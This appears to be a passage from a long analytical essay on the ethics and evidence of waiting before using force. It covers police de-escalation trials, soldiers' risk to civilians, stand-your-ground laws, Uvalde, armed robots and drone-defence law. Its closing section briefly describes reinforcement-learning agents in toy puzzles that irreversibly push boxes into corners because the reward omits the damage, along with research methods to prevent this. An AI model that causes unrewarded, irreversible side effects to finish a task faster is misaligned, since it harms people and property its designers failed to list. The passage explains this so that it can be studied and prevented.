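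Experts hired by the county prosecutor considered the shooting reasonable, partly because Loehmann had so little time. One of them, Lamar Sims, said that Loehmann was in great danger because he was within feet of Rice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Was fatal shooting of Tamir Rice justified*. Noble accepts that Loehmann had to make a split-second decision at that distance, but blames the approach for putting him there. Sims judged the last two seconds, while Noble also judged the drive across the grass.

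## Field trials of training police to slow down

Noble thinks the officers in the Tamir Rice case should have stopped farther away and taken time to watch. Many American police now learn to do this in de-escalation training, which covers how to calm a confrontation so that they need less force or none. More than 90% of American police academies taught de-escalation by 2022, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Effective Is Police De-Escalation Training?* At first, the academies had almost no evidence that it worked. For *Does de-escalation training work?* (2020), Engel, McManus and Herold searched every profession for evaluations and found 64, mostly from nursing and psychiatry and none from policing. Several police departments have since run trials.

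### What ICAT teaches

The course with the most evidence behind it is ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics). The Police Executive Research Forum, an organisation of police leaders, introduced it in 2016, and hundreds of agencies have adopted it. It is meant for encounters with people who are in crisis, for example because of mental illness or drugs, and who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun.

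Officers learn a decision model with five steps:

1. Gather information.
2. Assess the situation, the threats and the risks.
3. Consider the law and the department's policy.
4. Identify the options and choose one.
5. Act, review the result and reassess.

If the action hasn't resolved the encounter, the officer goes back to the first step with what he has learned. This resembles the repeated looks in Wald's test, except that the model sets no limits at which the officer must act or stand down, so he has to decide for himself when to stop.

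Two of the tactics in the course give officers more time. The "reaction gap" strategy is to keep enough distance from a person that the officer can react if the person moves first, preferably with something solid in between. A tactical pause is a short stop before officers close in, so that they can compare what they know and agree on a plan. The rest covers how to recognise a crisis, how to talk to someone in one, how to deal with people who want the police to shoot them, and when to step in if a colleague is going too far.

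### Training districts in a random order

*Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large trial, which took place in Louisville, Kentucky. The police department couldn't take all its officers off duty at once, so the researchers used a stepped-wedge design. They sorted the nine patrol divisions, none of which had taken the course, into three groups and randomly chose the order in which the groups took it.

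While some groups were still waiting to be trained, the researchers could compare a trained group with its own past and with the waiting groups. The second comparison helps them avoid mistaking a citywide change for an effect of the course. If a cold winter keeps people indoors, for example, police use of force should fall in every group, trained or not.

Between February and November 2019, Louisville gave 1,049 officers two eight-hour days of training each. After the training, use of force fell by 28%, injuries to the people officers confronted fell by 26%, and injuries to officers fell by 36%.

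*Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the trial in Indianapolis. The city trained 1,563 officers between May 2022 and May 2023, with its six patrol districts divided into three pairs. It was short of officers, so it cut the course to one eight-hour day and dropped the practice scenarios. Many officers already knew the ideas from other training, and fewer than half said the course taught them anything new.

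The table gives the changes over roughly the first year after training. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals worked out from the standard errors in the Indianapolis report.

| Monthly number of | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| People subjected to force | −19.6% | −25% to −13% |
| People injured by force | −25.2% | −34% to −15% |
| Force incidents in which an officer was hurt | +2.9% | −11% to +19% |
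| People arrested | −15.3% | −19% to −12% |

With six more months of data, force was still down by 18.3% and injuries to the people confronted by 21.8%.

These ranges are probably too narrow. The statistical model uses 348 observations, one for each district in each month, but the researchers randomised only the order in which three groups trained. Three groups can train in only six orders, so even if training had no effect, the order drawn would match the fall in force better than any other one time in six. The similar result in Louisville therefore adds more evidence than extra months of data from Indianapolis would.

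After May 2023, Indianapolis also had no untrained districts left for comparison, so the finding that the effect lasted for 18 months relies heavily on comparing the districts with their own past, which includes a year of unusually high force during the pandemic. Average monthly force fell in all six districts, by 8% to 31%, but the Northeast district accounted for nearly half of the total drop.

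### Did officers use less force or make fewer arrests?

Force often accompanies an arrest, so a department that makes fewer arrests will normally use less force. Arrests in Indianapolis fell by 15.3% after the training. Engel and colleagues found that force fell only about 5% further than arrests. They conclude that the independent effect of the training was to reduce force by between 5.0% and 19.6%.

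Which figure is better depends on why arrests fell. If trained officers calmed people down and then had no reason to arrest them, the whole 19.6% is due to the training. If arrests fell because there was less crime or because the department was short of officers, the 5% is more accurate. The 5% is uncertain, with a 95% range from a fall of 13% to a rise of 3%. The evidence is somewhat better for injuries to the people confronted, which fell 11.5% further than arrests, though the range for that estimate also just includes zero.

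Another worry is that the figures come from officers' reports of their own use of force. A course that discourages force might also make officers less willing to report a push or a wrist hold. But injuries are harder to leave out of a report, and they fell at least as much as force did.

### Chicago's course in second thoughts

Chicago tested a different kind of training, in which officers practised finding more than one explanation for what they saw. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) calls it Situational Decision-making. It takes 16 hours, in four sessions several weeks apart. In one exercise officers describe only what a camera would record, so they can report that a man won't hand over his ID but must leave out any inference that he means it as an insult. Officers also learn to ask themselves "What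 else could I be missing?"

The researchers randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 officers to the course, while the rest took the department's usual training. Randomising individual officers makes large chance differences between the groups much less likely than randomising three groups of districts does. But trained and untrained officers worked the same shifts and could influence each other, which would make the course look less effective than it was.

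In the four months after the course, trained officers used non-lethal force about 29 times a month per 1,000 officers, compared with 38 times for the others. That is 23% less, but the 95% range runs from no difference to 47% less. The estimated effect was almost zero in the next four months and about half its original size in the four after that. Over the whole year, the estimated reduction was 12%.

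Tests at the police academy suggest how the course worked. Officers looked at photographs of ambiguous scenes, such as a person reaching through a car window, and decided whether they were seeing a crime. Trained officers remembered more of the details that counted against their conclusion, and they decided slightly faster.

In a simulator, trained officers were about five percentage points more likely than the others to shoot people who posed a direct and deadly threat, and no more likely to shoot people who did not. But the trained officers had practised on simulators during the course, which may have helped them.

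The trainers in Chicago wanted officers to make better use of whatever time they had, and did not tell them to slow down. In terms of the earlier calculation, the Chicago course improves the signal, whereas ICAT also tries to make the wait longer and safer. The Chicago result therefore supports training officers to doubt their first impression, but it isn't evidence for waiting longer.

### The evidence by 2026

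In *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training*, Engel and Cherkauskas (2026) found eight studies, all American, that measured what officers did on the job and had an adequate comparison group. Engel led three of them, including one that found no effect.

| Place and course | Force | Injuries to people confronted | Injuries to officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville, ICAT | Down 28% | Down 26% | Down 36% |
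| Indianapolis, short ICAT | Down 20% | Down 25% | No clear change |
| Camden County, New Jersey, ICAT | Down 40% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chicago, Situational Decision-making | Down 23% | Too few to judge | Days off down 48% |
| Tempe, Arizona, local course | No clear change | Down 58% | No clear change |
| Cincinnati, local course based on ICAT | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
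| Virginia Beach, Basic Skills of Influence | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fayetteville and Tucson, Tact, Tactics and Trust | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |

Only ICAT and the Chicago course have reduced force overall, and the evidence for ICAT is weaker than its three successes suggest. The 40% fall in serious uses of force in Camden County comes from a comparison with 36 other large police departments in New Jersey. An analysis of individual Camden officers found no significant effect of the training. Cincinnati's course, which was based on ICAT, improved none of the three outcomes. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that its sessions were too far apart, but the Chicago course reduced force with weeks between sessions.

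The Tempe result is harder to interpret. Trained officers spent more time on scene and used more of the skills they had learned. They used force about as often as untrained officers but injured far fewer people. The extra time may have let them use gentler kinds of force when they couldn't avoid force altogether. However, the department trained only 216 officers, so the 58% figure is probably not very precise.

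*Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) used body camera footage to see how officers in Virginia Beach behaved after an 11-hour course. Officers communicated better, but their use of force did not clearly fall. Justin Nix, one of the researchers, concludes in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that departments should value the better communication for its own sake and combine the training with other reforms if they want less force.

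Very few uses of force in these trials were shootings. Officers in Indianapolis mostly used strikes, takedowns, Tasers and pepper spray, and the main analysis left out cases in which they only pointed a gun. In Chicago, the 2,070 officers used lethal force in 20 incidents in the year after the course, too few to show whether the training made a difference. The trials are good evidence that some training reduces injuries, but they can't show that it prevents the mistaken shootings described earlier.

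### Which part of the training works?

The ICAT trials tested slowing down together with other skills. Officers in Indianapolis learned to keep their distance and pause, but they also learned, on the same day, to talk to people in crisis and restrain an overeager colleague. The department was also promoting de-escalation in its policies and other courses. If force fell because officers talked to people more skilfully, it might have fallen just as much even if they hadn't waited longer.

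In surveys four months after the course, 45% of respondents said they had often or frequently used the reaction gap strategy in the previous 60 days. About half had seldom or never used the tactical pause or the decision model, and a fifth said they did not remember the model. In their latest encounter with a person in crisis, 77% said they had frequently used the reaction gap strategy and 82% the communication skills. Only about a third of the officers surveyed replied, and those who liked the course may have been more likely to do so.

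Keeping a distance is therefore more likely than the formal pause to have contributed to the benefit. But officers who kept their distance usually talked as well, so the surveys can't separate the effects of distance and talking.

Officers' enthusiasm for the training faded, but the reduction in their use of force lasted. Right after the course, 69% found it useful, but only 54% did four months later. Their attitudes to force and to dealing with the public had largely returned to where they started, though their attitudes to people in crisis remained better. Use of force may have stayed down because officers kept their new habits after losing interest in the ideas behind them, or because of the department's policies. Supervisors probably contributed less, since fewer than a quarter of them said they often did anything specific to reinforce the training.

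From July 2023, Indianapolis also required officers who used force to record what they had tried first. They reported creating distance from 45% of the people involved, using a barrier with 34% and allowing extra time with 34%. These records can't show how well the tactics work, because they leave out encounters where officers tried them and didn't need force.

A better test would be to teach one group of officers to use distance and pauses, another to communicate, and a third to do both. None of the eight studies did this. Researchers could also use body cameras to measure how far away officers stood and how long they waited, and check whether the officers who waited longer used less force in similar encounters.

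### Are officers less safe when they wait?

Officers have reason to take seriously the objection that hesitating could get them killed. Before the Indianapolis course, 90.5% of those surveyed agreed that they had a good chance of being assaulted on the job.

Five of the eight studies measured injuries to officers. Injuries fell in two and showed no clear change in three. Engel and Cherkauskas want police leaders to present de-escalation as a way of keeping officers safe, and they write that the evidence increasingly suggests it can reduce officers' injuries. This claim is too optimistic because it depends on the results from Louisville and Chicago, and the Chicago figure does not measure injuries from confrontations.

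Trained officers in Chicago took 0.61 days off a month for injuries on duty, compared with 1.18 days for the others. The 95% range for the difference is 0.23 to 0.92 days, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the figure includes every kind of injury on duty, including those from car crashes and falls, and the researchers had not listed it among their outcomes before the trial. The effect disappeared after four months. In the last four months of the year the trained officers took more days off than the others, though that difference could easily be chance. Over the whole year, the estimates average about 0.12 fewer days a month for trained officers. The result provides little evidence that teaching officers to think again protects them from attack, though it is good evidence that the course did not make them much less safe.

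The Indianapolis figures address the objection more directly because they count force incidents in which an officer was hurt. There were about 15 a month across the city. Over the longer follow-up, the estimated change was a rise of 6%, with a range from a fall of 7% to a rise of 21%. The change was not significant, but the top of that range would mean about three more such incidents a month, so the result is reassuring only to a department that expected a large increase.

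The same figures can also be read less favorably, because officers' injuries did not fall even though officers made 15.3% fewer arrests and so should have faced fewer of the struggles in which they get hurt. Engel and colleagues compared the declines in use of force and in injuries to the people police confronted against the decline in arrests. The same calculation for officers' injuries gives a rise of about 22% relative to arrests, with a range of 5% to 41%.

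This could mean that waiting made each arrest more dangerous, or that trained officers settled the easy cases without an arrest, so more of the remaining arrests involved people who fought. In that case no individual officer was worse off, and the total number of injuries, which hardly changed, is the better measure. Like the other Indianapolis figures, the calculation is weak because it depends on three groups of districts, but it is still a reason to treat the question as open.

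Louisville's 36% fall points the other way. Its officers spent a full day on practice scenarios and practical exercises, which Indianapolis left out. Rehearsing distance and cover may be what protects officers, but the trials can't confirm this because the two cities differed in many other ways. For example, Louisville had not promoted de-escalation before, and its trial ended before the upheavals in American policing in 2020.

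The Indianapolis count also leaves out some of the injuries that critics fear, because it covers only incidents in which force was used. If someone hurts an officer who is waiting and nobody then uses force, the injury isn't counted. The data also don't show how serious the injuries were, so a sprained wrist counts the same as a stab wound. A course could therefore lower the total by reducing minor injuries from wrestling with suspects, even if it made a serious attack slightly more likely.

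Officer deaths are far too rare for trials of this size to measure the training's effect on them. Suppose attackers kill one officer in 10,000 each year. A department with 1,563 officers would then have a 79% chance of losing none to attackers in 18 months. If the training doubled the danger, the department would still have a 63% chance of losing none. Researchers would have to combine records from many departments over many years to detect even a doubling.

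The trials also don't show how safe it is to wait when the other person has a gun. Blair and colleagues found that officers in that situation can't count on firing first. ICAT is meant for encounters with people who don't have guns, and for those encounters the trials so far offer little support for the objection that slowing down endangers officers. Officers facing someone who may be holding a gun still have to rely mainly on laboratory results and their own estimate of the danger.

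The studies also provide little information about other people at the scene. Engel and Cherkauskas mainly compare use of force and injuries to officers and the people they confront. If a man hurts a neighbour or relative while officers keep their distance, those figures don't include the injury.

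## Who should bear the risk of waiting

The calculations so far have given harm to an officer the same weight as equal harm to the man in front of him. People who think officers have a duty to accept danger would give the officer's harm less weight, while those who think nobody should have to risk death for the sake of a possible attacker would give it more. Let w be the weight on the agent's own harm, so that at w = 3 a wound to the officer counts three times as much as the same wound to a harmless man.

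Suppose an attack during the wait would hurt only the officer. The expected harm of waiting for a perfect signal then becomes wpqD instead of pqD, and waiting is better than shooting at once while

p/(1 − p) < H/(wqD)

The left side is the odds that the man is a threat. With the usual figures (H = D = 100 and q = 0.3), the break-even points are:

| Weight on the officer's own harm (w) | He should wait while p is below |
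|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 |

At p = 0.6, an officer should shoot if w is 3 and wait if w is 1. At p = 0.2, he should wait if w is anything below about 13, so people who disagree sharply about an officer's duties can still agree that he should wait when the man is probably harmless.

The weight w applies only to harm that falls on the agent. If Dₐ is the harm to the agent and Dₒ the harm to other people, the right side becomes H/(q(wDₐ + Dₒ)). For an officer with w = 0.1, the break-even point drops from 0.97 to 0.86 if half of the 100 units of harm would fall on a bystander. If all of them would, it drops to 0.77, and the officer's willingness to risk his own life no longer affects it.

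### Soldiers and civilians

Philosophers have debated who should bear this risk mostly in connection with war. In the First World War, a British soldier named Frank Richards had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. He worried that he might kill civilians, so he shouted a warning first, although this gave any Germans the chance to come out shooting. The political philosopher Michael Walzer holds that Richards did what we should expect of any soldier. In his view, soldiers must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also take precautions against them, including some that put the soldiers themselves at risk.

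Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, assigns hypothetical odds to the case. If there are Germans in the cellar, Richards has a 50% chance of being killed or injured if he shouts, and no risk if he throws the grenade without warning. If there are civilians, they escape if he shouts and are killed or injured if he doesn't. Luban divides the extra risk to civilians by the extra risk to the soldier and calls the result the risk transfer ratio. If one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, Richards runs a 5% risk by shouting, and Luban puts the ratio at 20 to 1.

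That figure leaves out the one cellar in ten with no civilians. Including it gives 18 to 1, which matches the inequality above. Richards should therefore shout unless he counts harm to himself as more than 18 times as important as harm to a civilian. If nine cellars in ten held Germans, he should shout only if he counted harm to himself as less than about a fifth as important as harm to a civilian.

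Luban adds that the size of the risk matters as well as the ratio. It may be fair to ask a soldier to accept a 5% chance of death or injury, but he thinks 50% is too much. On this view, there is a limit to the risk a soldier must accept, and no choice of w can express it. Walzer told Luban that he had assumed the danger to Richards was minimal.

In 2005, the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed a different rule for armies fighting terrorists. Under their rule, soldiers should give priority first to the safety of civilians who are citizens of their state or live under its effective control, then to their own safety, and only then to that of other civilians. The weight w is therefore below 1 for the first group of civilians and above 1 for the second.

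Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that a civilian's nationality is irrelevant. They imagined fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seizing an Israeli kibbutz. The civilians inside might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against it, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah had brought in as human shields. Margalit and Walzer thought Israeli soldiers should take the same risks in all four cases. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin called these cases a straw man, because a kibbutz is under Israel's effective control. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army that controls a place does not need to attack it.

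One argument for a low weight comes from the soldier's role. Luban thinks that taking risks for others is a core part of some jobs, such as policing, firefighting and soldiering. He asked several US Army officers who taught ethics, and they all thought soldiers should accept some risk to spare civilians. One major who had fought in Iraq would not rank a soldier's life below a civilian's, but insisted that soldiers must not rank their own lives above civilians' lives.

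Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, reply that soldiers' pride in taking such risks doesn't make it their duty to take them. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and that the state has to justify every danger it sends him into. They think the need to defeat terrorists justifies the ordinary dangers of a mission, but nothing justifies extra danger to spare civilians outside the state's control. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, accepts that governments owe their soldiers reasons for the dangers they face, and says that trying not to kill innocent people is one such reason.

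A second argument for sparing soldiers the risk is that they haven't consented to it. A letter to The New York Review of Books pointed out that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts, and argued that death is an occupational risk only for professionals. Kasher and Yadlin doubt that even volunteers agree to whatever the state may ask, just as a person's willingness to be a slave would not justify slavery. This is a good reason not to treat enlistment as consent to everything. But the civilians in the cellar haven't consented either, so lack of consent alone can't justify putting the soldier's safety ahead of theirs.

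The two sides also disagree about who created the danger. Kasher and Yadlin blame terrorists who wear no uniform and attack from among their neighbours. Walzer agrees that the terrorists are primarily responsible but denies that they are solely responsible. Luban points out that the immediate danger to the civilians comes from the soldiers' own weapons. He compares the soldiers to someone whose blasting work goes wrong and who must either take a risk to control the danger or run and leave bystanders exposed to it. An army may owe its own citizens special protection from the enemy, but Luban thinks it owes everyone the same care to avoid harming them itself, just as a driver owes foreign pedestrians as much care as those at home.

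Luban's argument seems the strongest of these, because a terrorist's guilt does not weaken the claim of a child next door who had no part in the fighting. It supports a weight of 1 or less when soldiers' own fire endangers civilians, though it can't determine how much less. Kasher and Yadlin have a stronger case when delay endangers the people the soldiers are defending. If rockets are landing on a town while soldiers work out who is in a building, the harm to the town belongs in Dₒ and counts in full.

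Some of the dispute is about facts. Kasher and Yadlin say that soldiers face mines, tunnels and aimed fire, while civilians can usually leave after a warning. They cite more than 150,000 warning calls that Israel made during its 2008–09 campaign in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer recall that in Vietnam many people stayed despite American warnings, because they were old or ill or had nowhere to go. Finding out whether anyone has stayed usually puts soldiers in danger. Walzer adds that civilians have suffered far more than soldiers in recent wars.

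Kasher and Yadlin also object that "some risk" is too vague to guide a commander. Walzer thinks nobody can be more precise from an academic office, and argues that Kasher and Yadlin's own principles commit them to accepting some extra risk to soldiers. They accept the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that do too much harm to civilians for the military gain. This rule sometimes excludes the attack that is safest for the soldiers. Such cases are rarer if the soldiers' safety counts as part of the military gain, as Kasher and Yadlin think it does. But Luban says the rule would exclude nothing if that safety counted without limit.

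The law of war doesn't specify how to weigh soldiers' safety against civilians'. Luban explains that it requires soldiers to take "feasible" precautions but doesn't define "feasible". He notes, however, that it doesn't distinguish between civilians by nationality. McMahan argues in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that, whatever the weighting, soldiers fighting for unjust aims can't be entitled to kill extra civilians to make themselves safer.

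### The duty to retreat

Self-defence law addresses the same choice for civilians. Under the traditional rule in many American states, a person who can retreat in complete safety must do so before using deadly force, except in their own home. The Model Penal Code, an influential 1962 template for state laws, includes a version of this rule.

The duty to retreat applies only when retreat is safe, so it doesn't require the defender to accept danger. When retreat is safe, q is zero, and the inequality favours waiting however much weight the defender puts on his own life. Someone who can't retreat safely may stay and shoot.

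Florida abolished the duty to retreat in 2005 for anyone who is lawfully present and reasonably believes that deadly force is necessary. Most American states now have a similar "stand your ground" rule, by statute or court decision. Supporters doubt that a frightened person can judge whether retreat is safe. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1921 that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife". Supporters also argue that innocent people should not have to give way to aggressors, and that more armed resistance will deter crime.

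Holmes's point is a good reason for juries to be lenient about mistakes. The argument about aggressors is less helpful in an unclear situation, because the defender may not know whether the other person is an aggressor. Two frightened people can mistake each other for the attacker, and a rule that encourages both to stay makes a false alarm more likely.

Three studies have measured how homicide changed after states changed their self-defence laws. Cheng and Hoekstra (2013) compared changes in crime in 21 states that expanded self-defence rights between 2000 and 2010 with changes in other states over the same years. Murders and non-negligent manslaughters rose by about 8%, or roughly 600 a year across the 21 states. Burglary, robbery and aggravated assault did not fall, so the study found no sign that the laws deterred crime.

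Humphreys, Gasparrini and Wiebe (2017) used Florida's monthly death records from 1999 to 2014 to check whether homicides broke from their earlier trend when the state's stand-your-ground law took effect. Homicides rose by 24%, with a 95% range of 16% to 33%, and homicides with a gun rose by 32%. They found no such rise in New York, New Jersey, Ohio and Virginia, which had no stand-your-ground laws at the time.

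Degli Esposti and colleagues (2022) extended this method to 23 states that passed such laws and 18 that did not. Homicides rose by about 8% on average, with a range of 4% to 12%. The rise was between 16% and 34% in Alabama, Florida, Georgia and Louisiana, but several other states, including Texas and Arizona, showed no clear change. Suicides did not change with the laws, which makes other explanations for the extra homicides, such as a general rise in gun ownership, less likely.

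These laws weren't assigned at random, and the differences between states suggest that their effect depends on local conditions. Death records also count justified killings by civilians as homicides, so some of the extra dead may have been real attackers. Florida's law changed the duty to retreat and also gave people who kill in self-defence immunity from prosecution and lawsuits. The studies therefore can't show how many of the dead would have lived if the killer had walked away. They are fairly good evidence that the laws as a whole increased killing in some states, and they don't support the claim that standing one's ground makes other people safer.

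### Uvalde

On 24 May 2022 a gunman with a rifle entered Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, and killed 19 children and two teachers. The first police officers entered within minutes and approached the two connected classrooms where he was shooting, but his gunfire grazed two of them and they retreated. Police then waited for shields, specialist officers and keys while children in the classrooms phoned for help. A team led by federal Border Patrol agents went in and killed the gunman about 77 minutes after the first officers had arrived. By the end, 376 officers had come to the school.

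A U.S. Department of Justice review in 2024 concluded that the most important failure was treating the gunman as a barricaded suspect, whom police can contain and wait out. American police training since the 1999 Columbine school shooting had taught officers to go straight towards a gunman who is attacking people. A committee of the Texas House of Representatives thought it plausible that some victims would have lived if rescue had come sooner.

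The officers in the corridor used distance, cover and time, which can be sensible when an officer faces an armed man alone. Here these tactics protected the officers and left the children with the gunman. The officers also had little to learn that could have changed the decision, because they had already heard him shooting.

In the earlier examples, waiting was dangerous for the officer and shooting made him safer. At Uvalde it was the other way round, so a high weight on the officers' own harm favoured waiting. Let A be the expected harm to officers from going in at once, and C the extra harm to the children from delay. Ignoring anything the officers might learn, waiting is right only if

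wA > C

Suppose each death counts as 100 units. If one officer would die in every two attempts to go in at once, A is 50. If two children would die because of the delay, C is 200. Waiting is then right only if an officer's life counts for more than four times as much as a child's. Steven McCraw, the head of the Texas state police, accused the school district's police chief, whom he called the commander at the scene, of having "decided to place the lives of officers before the lives of children". The chief said he had not considered himself in command and had wanted to clear the other classrooms first.

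An officer who holds fire while a man reaches into his pocket accepts a risk to himself, perhaps out of duty or generosity. An officer who stays in the corridor passes the risk to the people behind the door, who never agreed to bear it. He needs a reason that would make sense to them, for example that a rushed entry would probably get more of them killed. The word "cautious" could describe both officers, which can hide this difference. Soldiers can also pass risk to others by acting, as Richards would have done if he had thrown his grenade without a warning.

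Many waits put both the people who wait and others at risk. After the officers in Phoenix backed away from the armed man, they and his neighbours were still in some danger, so the officers began to evacuate the neighbours.

### Machines that need not protect themselves

A machine might be able to wait longer than any person should have to. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that armed robots could eventually behave more ethically in war than soldiers do. His first reason is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself when it is unsure of its target. A commander can sacrifice it, so it can hold fire where a soldier might shoot out of fear. In the inequality, the robot's w is close to zero. At w = 0.1 it should wait until it is 97% sure of a threat, and at zero it should wait however sure it is, provided a clear signal is coming.

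To support the comparison, Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10% admitted mistreating civilians, defined as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. The survey shows that anger and stress lead to abuse, which a robot might avoid, but it doesn't show how often soldiers kill harmless people because they fear for their own lives.

The argument also depends on what the robot can learn by waiting. Arkin lists the ability to tell combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain. If a robot's sensors can't distinguish a farmer with a tool from a fighter with a rifle, holding fire for ten minutes doesn't improve its decision, and a robot that never fires would do just as well.

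The low weight applies only to damage to the robot itself. If the robot is guarding a convoy and an attack would kill the drivers, their deaths count in full and the break-even point returns to 0.77. A guard robot that waited as though only it were at risk would repeat the mistake made at Uvalde.

Losing the machine may matter too. In June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone that cost $176 million. Stamper (2021), in *Life, Liberty, and Property?*, notes that a captured craft can do its owner more harm than a destroyed one, because the other side can study it. Losing a drone that was watching for attacks on a ship also endangers the crew. These harms are usually smaller than a human death, but they make w greater than zero.

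The people who write a robot's rules decide how much weight its safety gets, whatever its design, and they may want speed. Arkin himself lists "faster target engagement" among the military benefits that encourage armies to deploy such systems. An army that buys robots to fire first has little use for their ability to hold fire. His argument therefore shows that robots could make restraint easier, which is a real advantage, but it gives no reason to expect that commanders will use it.

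### When opponents know you will wait

A robot that always holds fire invites attack once its opponents know this. More of the people who approach it will be attackers, which raises p, and they can choose their moment, which raises q. Suppose p rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and q from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected harm of waiting then goes up eightfold:

| | Before opponents know | After they know |
|---|---|---|
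| Wait, only the robot at risk (w = 0.1) | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Wait, people at risk | 6 | 48 |
| Shoot at once | 80 | 40 |

If only the robot is at risk, it should still wait. If it is guarding people, waiting now does more expected harm than shooting at once. The objection that waiting can be exploited is therefore weak for a surveillance drone but serious for a bodyguard. For a bodyguard, it may be better to reduce q, for example by putting the people behind armour, since shooting at once still has an expected harm of 40.

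Kasher and Yadlin similarly argue, against Walzer's view of soldiers, that terrorists have more reason to hide among civilians if armies treat every civilian as they would treat their own citizens. Margalit and Walzer accept that terrorists can use civilians as cover only because soldiers respect civilians' immunity, but they reply that soldiers who look for ways to spare civilians are still fighting, and should build the risks they accept into their tactics. This is a fair answer to the charge that restraint means giving up, but it doesn't show that restraint has no effect on where terrorists hide. A complete calculation would include that effect and the civilians a less careful army would kill.

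### Whether force may defend an uncrewed craft

States have already tested how much interference with uncrewed craft their opponents will accept. Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, quotes a remark that such craft make tempting targets because they "have no mothers", and describes four incidents involving American craft in international waters or airspace. Iranian jets fired at a Predator drone in 2012 and missed. China seized an underwater vehicle in the South China Sea in 2016 and returned it after protests. In June 2019 an Iranian missile missed a Reaper drone, and later that month another destroyed a Global Hawk drone, which Iran said had entered its airspace.

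President Trump reportedly ordered strikes on Iran after it shot down a US Global Hawk drone, then called them off because of concern about unintended casualties. The United States reportedly carried out cyber operations against Iranian missile systems instead.

The legal question is whether the strikes would have been self-defence. The United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States applies it to any unlawful use of force. In January 2020 the American government told the Security Council that the destruction of the Global Hawk had been an armed attack, and cited it in justifying its killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

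Stamper found little support for this position. America's traditional allies took no view on its legality, and a UN expert on unlawful killings called it "questionable". The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Scott Anderson thought most observers would allow only responses short of military force, partly because the Iranian missile could not have killed anyone. But Stamper argues that destroying an uncrewed military craft can be an armed attack, because such craft represent the state as crewed warships do. She thinks the usual requirements that force be necessary and proportionate would limit the response, and she recommends a non-binding international agreement so that states know what to expect.

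States have also not agreed whether an uncrewed boat is legally a vessel, which affects its right to sail freely and its immunity from seizure (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025, *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*). The United States claims immunity for its craft, but China and Iran have both seized some and called the seizures lawful. Baker (2025) argues in *Caught in the Undertow* that such gaps let states harass each other with few legal consequences, and that a state that misjudges its opponent's tolerance may set off a conflict it did not expect.

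A state with a legal right to use force would still have to decide whether it should. Bombing a missile site to avenge a drone means killing people over property, so placing little value on the drone is a reason for restraint. Reynolds and Nasu (2025), in *The Legality of Electromagnetic Interference with Maritime Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that force against another uncrewed craft may be easier to justify because it endangers no human life.

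Reynolds and Nasu point out that jamming a craft's signals is generally not a use of force. In July 2019, according to the United States, one of its warships jammed and brought down an Iranian drone that had come close and ignored repeated warnings. Iran denied losing a drone. Reynolds and Nasu also describe how a ship might gain time by briefly cutting the link between a drone and its operator, after which the drone would normally fly home. A state that responds this way can make interference with its machines less rewarding without killing anyone, though both writers warn that the other side may see even jamming as escalation.

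## Training machines to avoid what cannot be undone

A robot may lose little by waiting, but it will hold back from an irreversible act only if its rules or training lead it to. Since about 2017, reinforcement learning researchers have tried to train agents to do this, mostly in small simulated worlds.

In reinforcement learning, a state is a full description of the agent's world at one moment, such as where the agent and every object are. Each action moves the agent to a new state and earns a reward, a number the designer chose. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the designer forgot to include something in the reward, destroying it doesn't lower the reward, so a trained agent may destroy it to save a single step.

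In a box puzzle by Leike and colleagues, the short route to the goal pushes a box into a corner for good, while a longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal, but a score it cannot see deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. They trained two standard algorithms on this and similar puzzles. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores, as expected, since nothing in their training penalised the damage.

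The designer could add the missing 10 points to the reward, but would have to do the same for every vase, file and bystander the agent might encounter. The methods below are attempts to find a general term that covers them all.

### Learning the way back

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies side by side. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning the world to its starting state. Before the agent takes an action a in state s, it checks Q_reset(s, a), the reward that the reset policy can expect to collect afterwards. It goes ahead only if

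Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

and otherwise hands control to the reset policy. If a successful return earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset is the probability of getting back. When the reset policy keeps failing, a person has to put things right.

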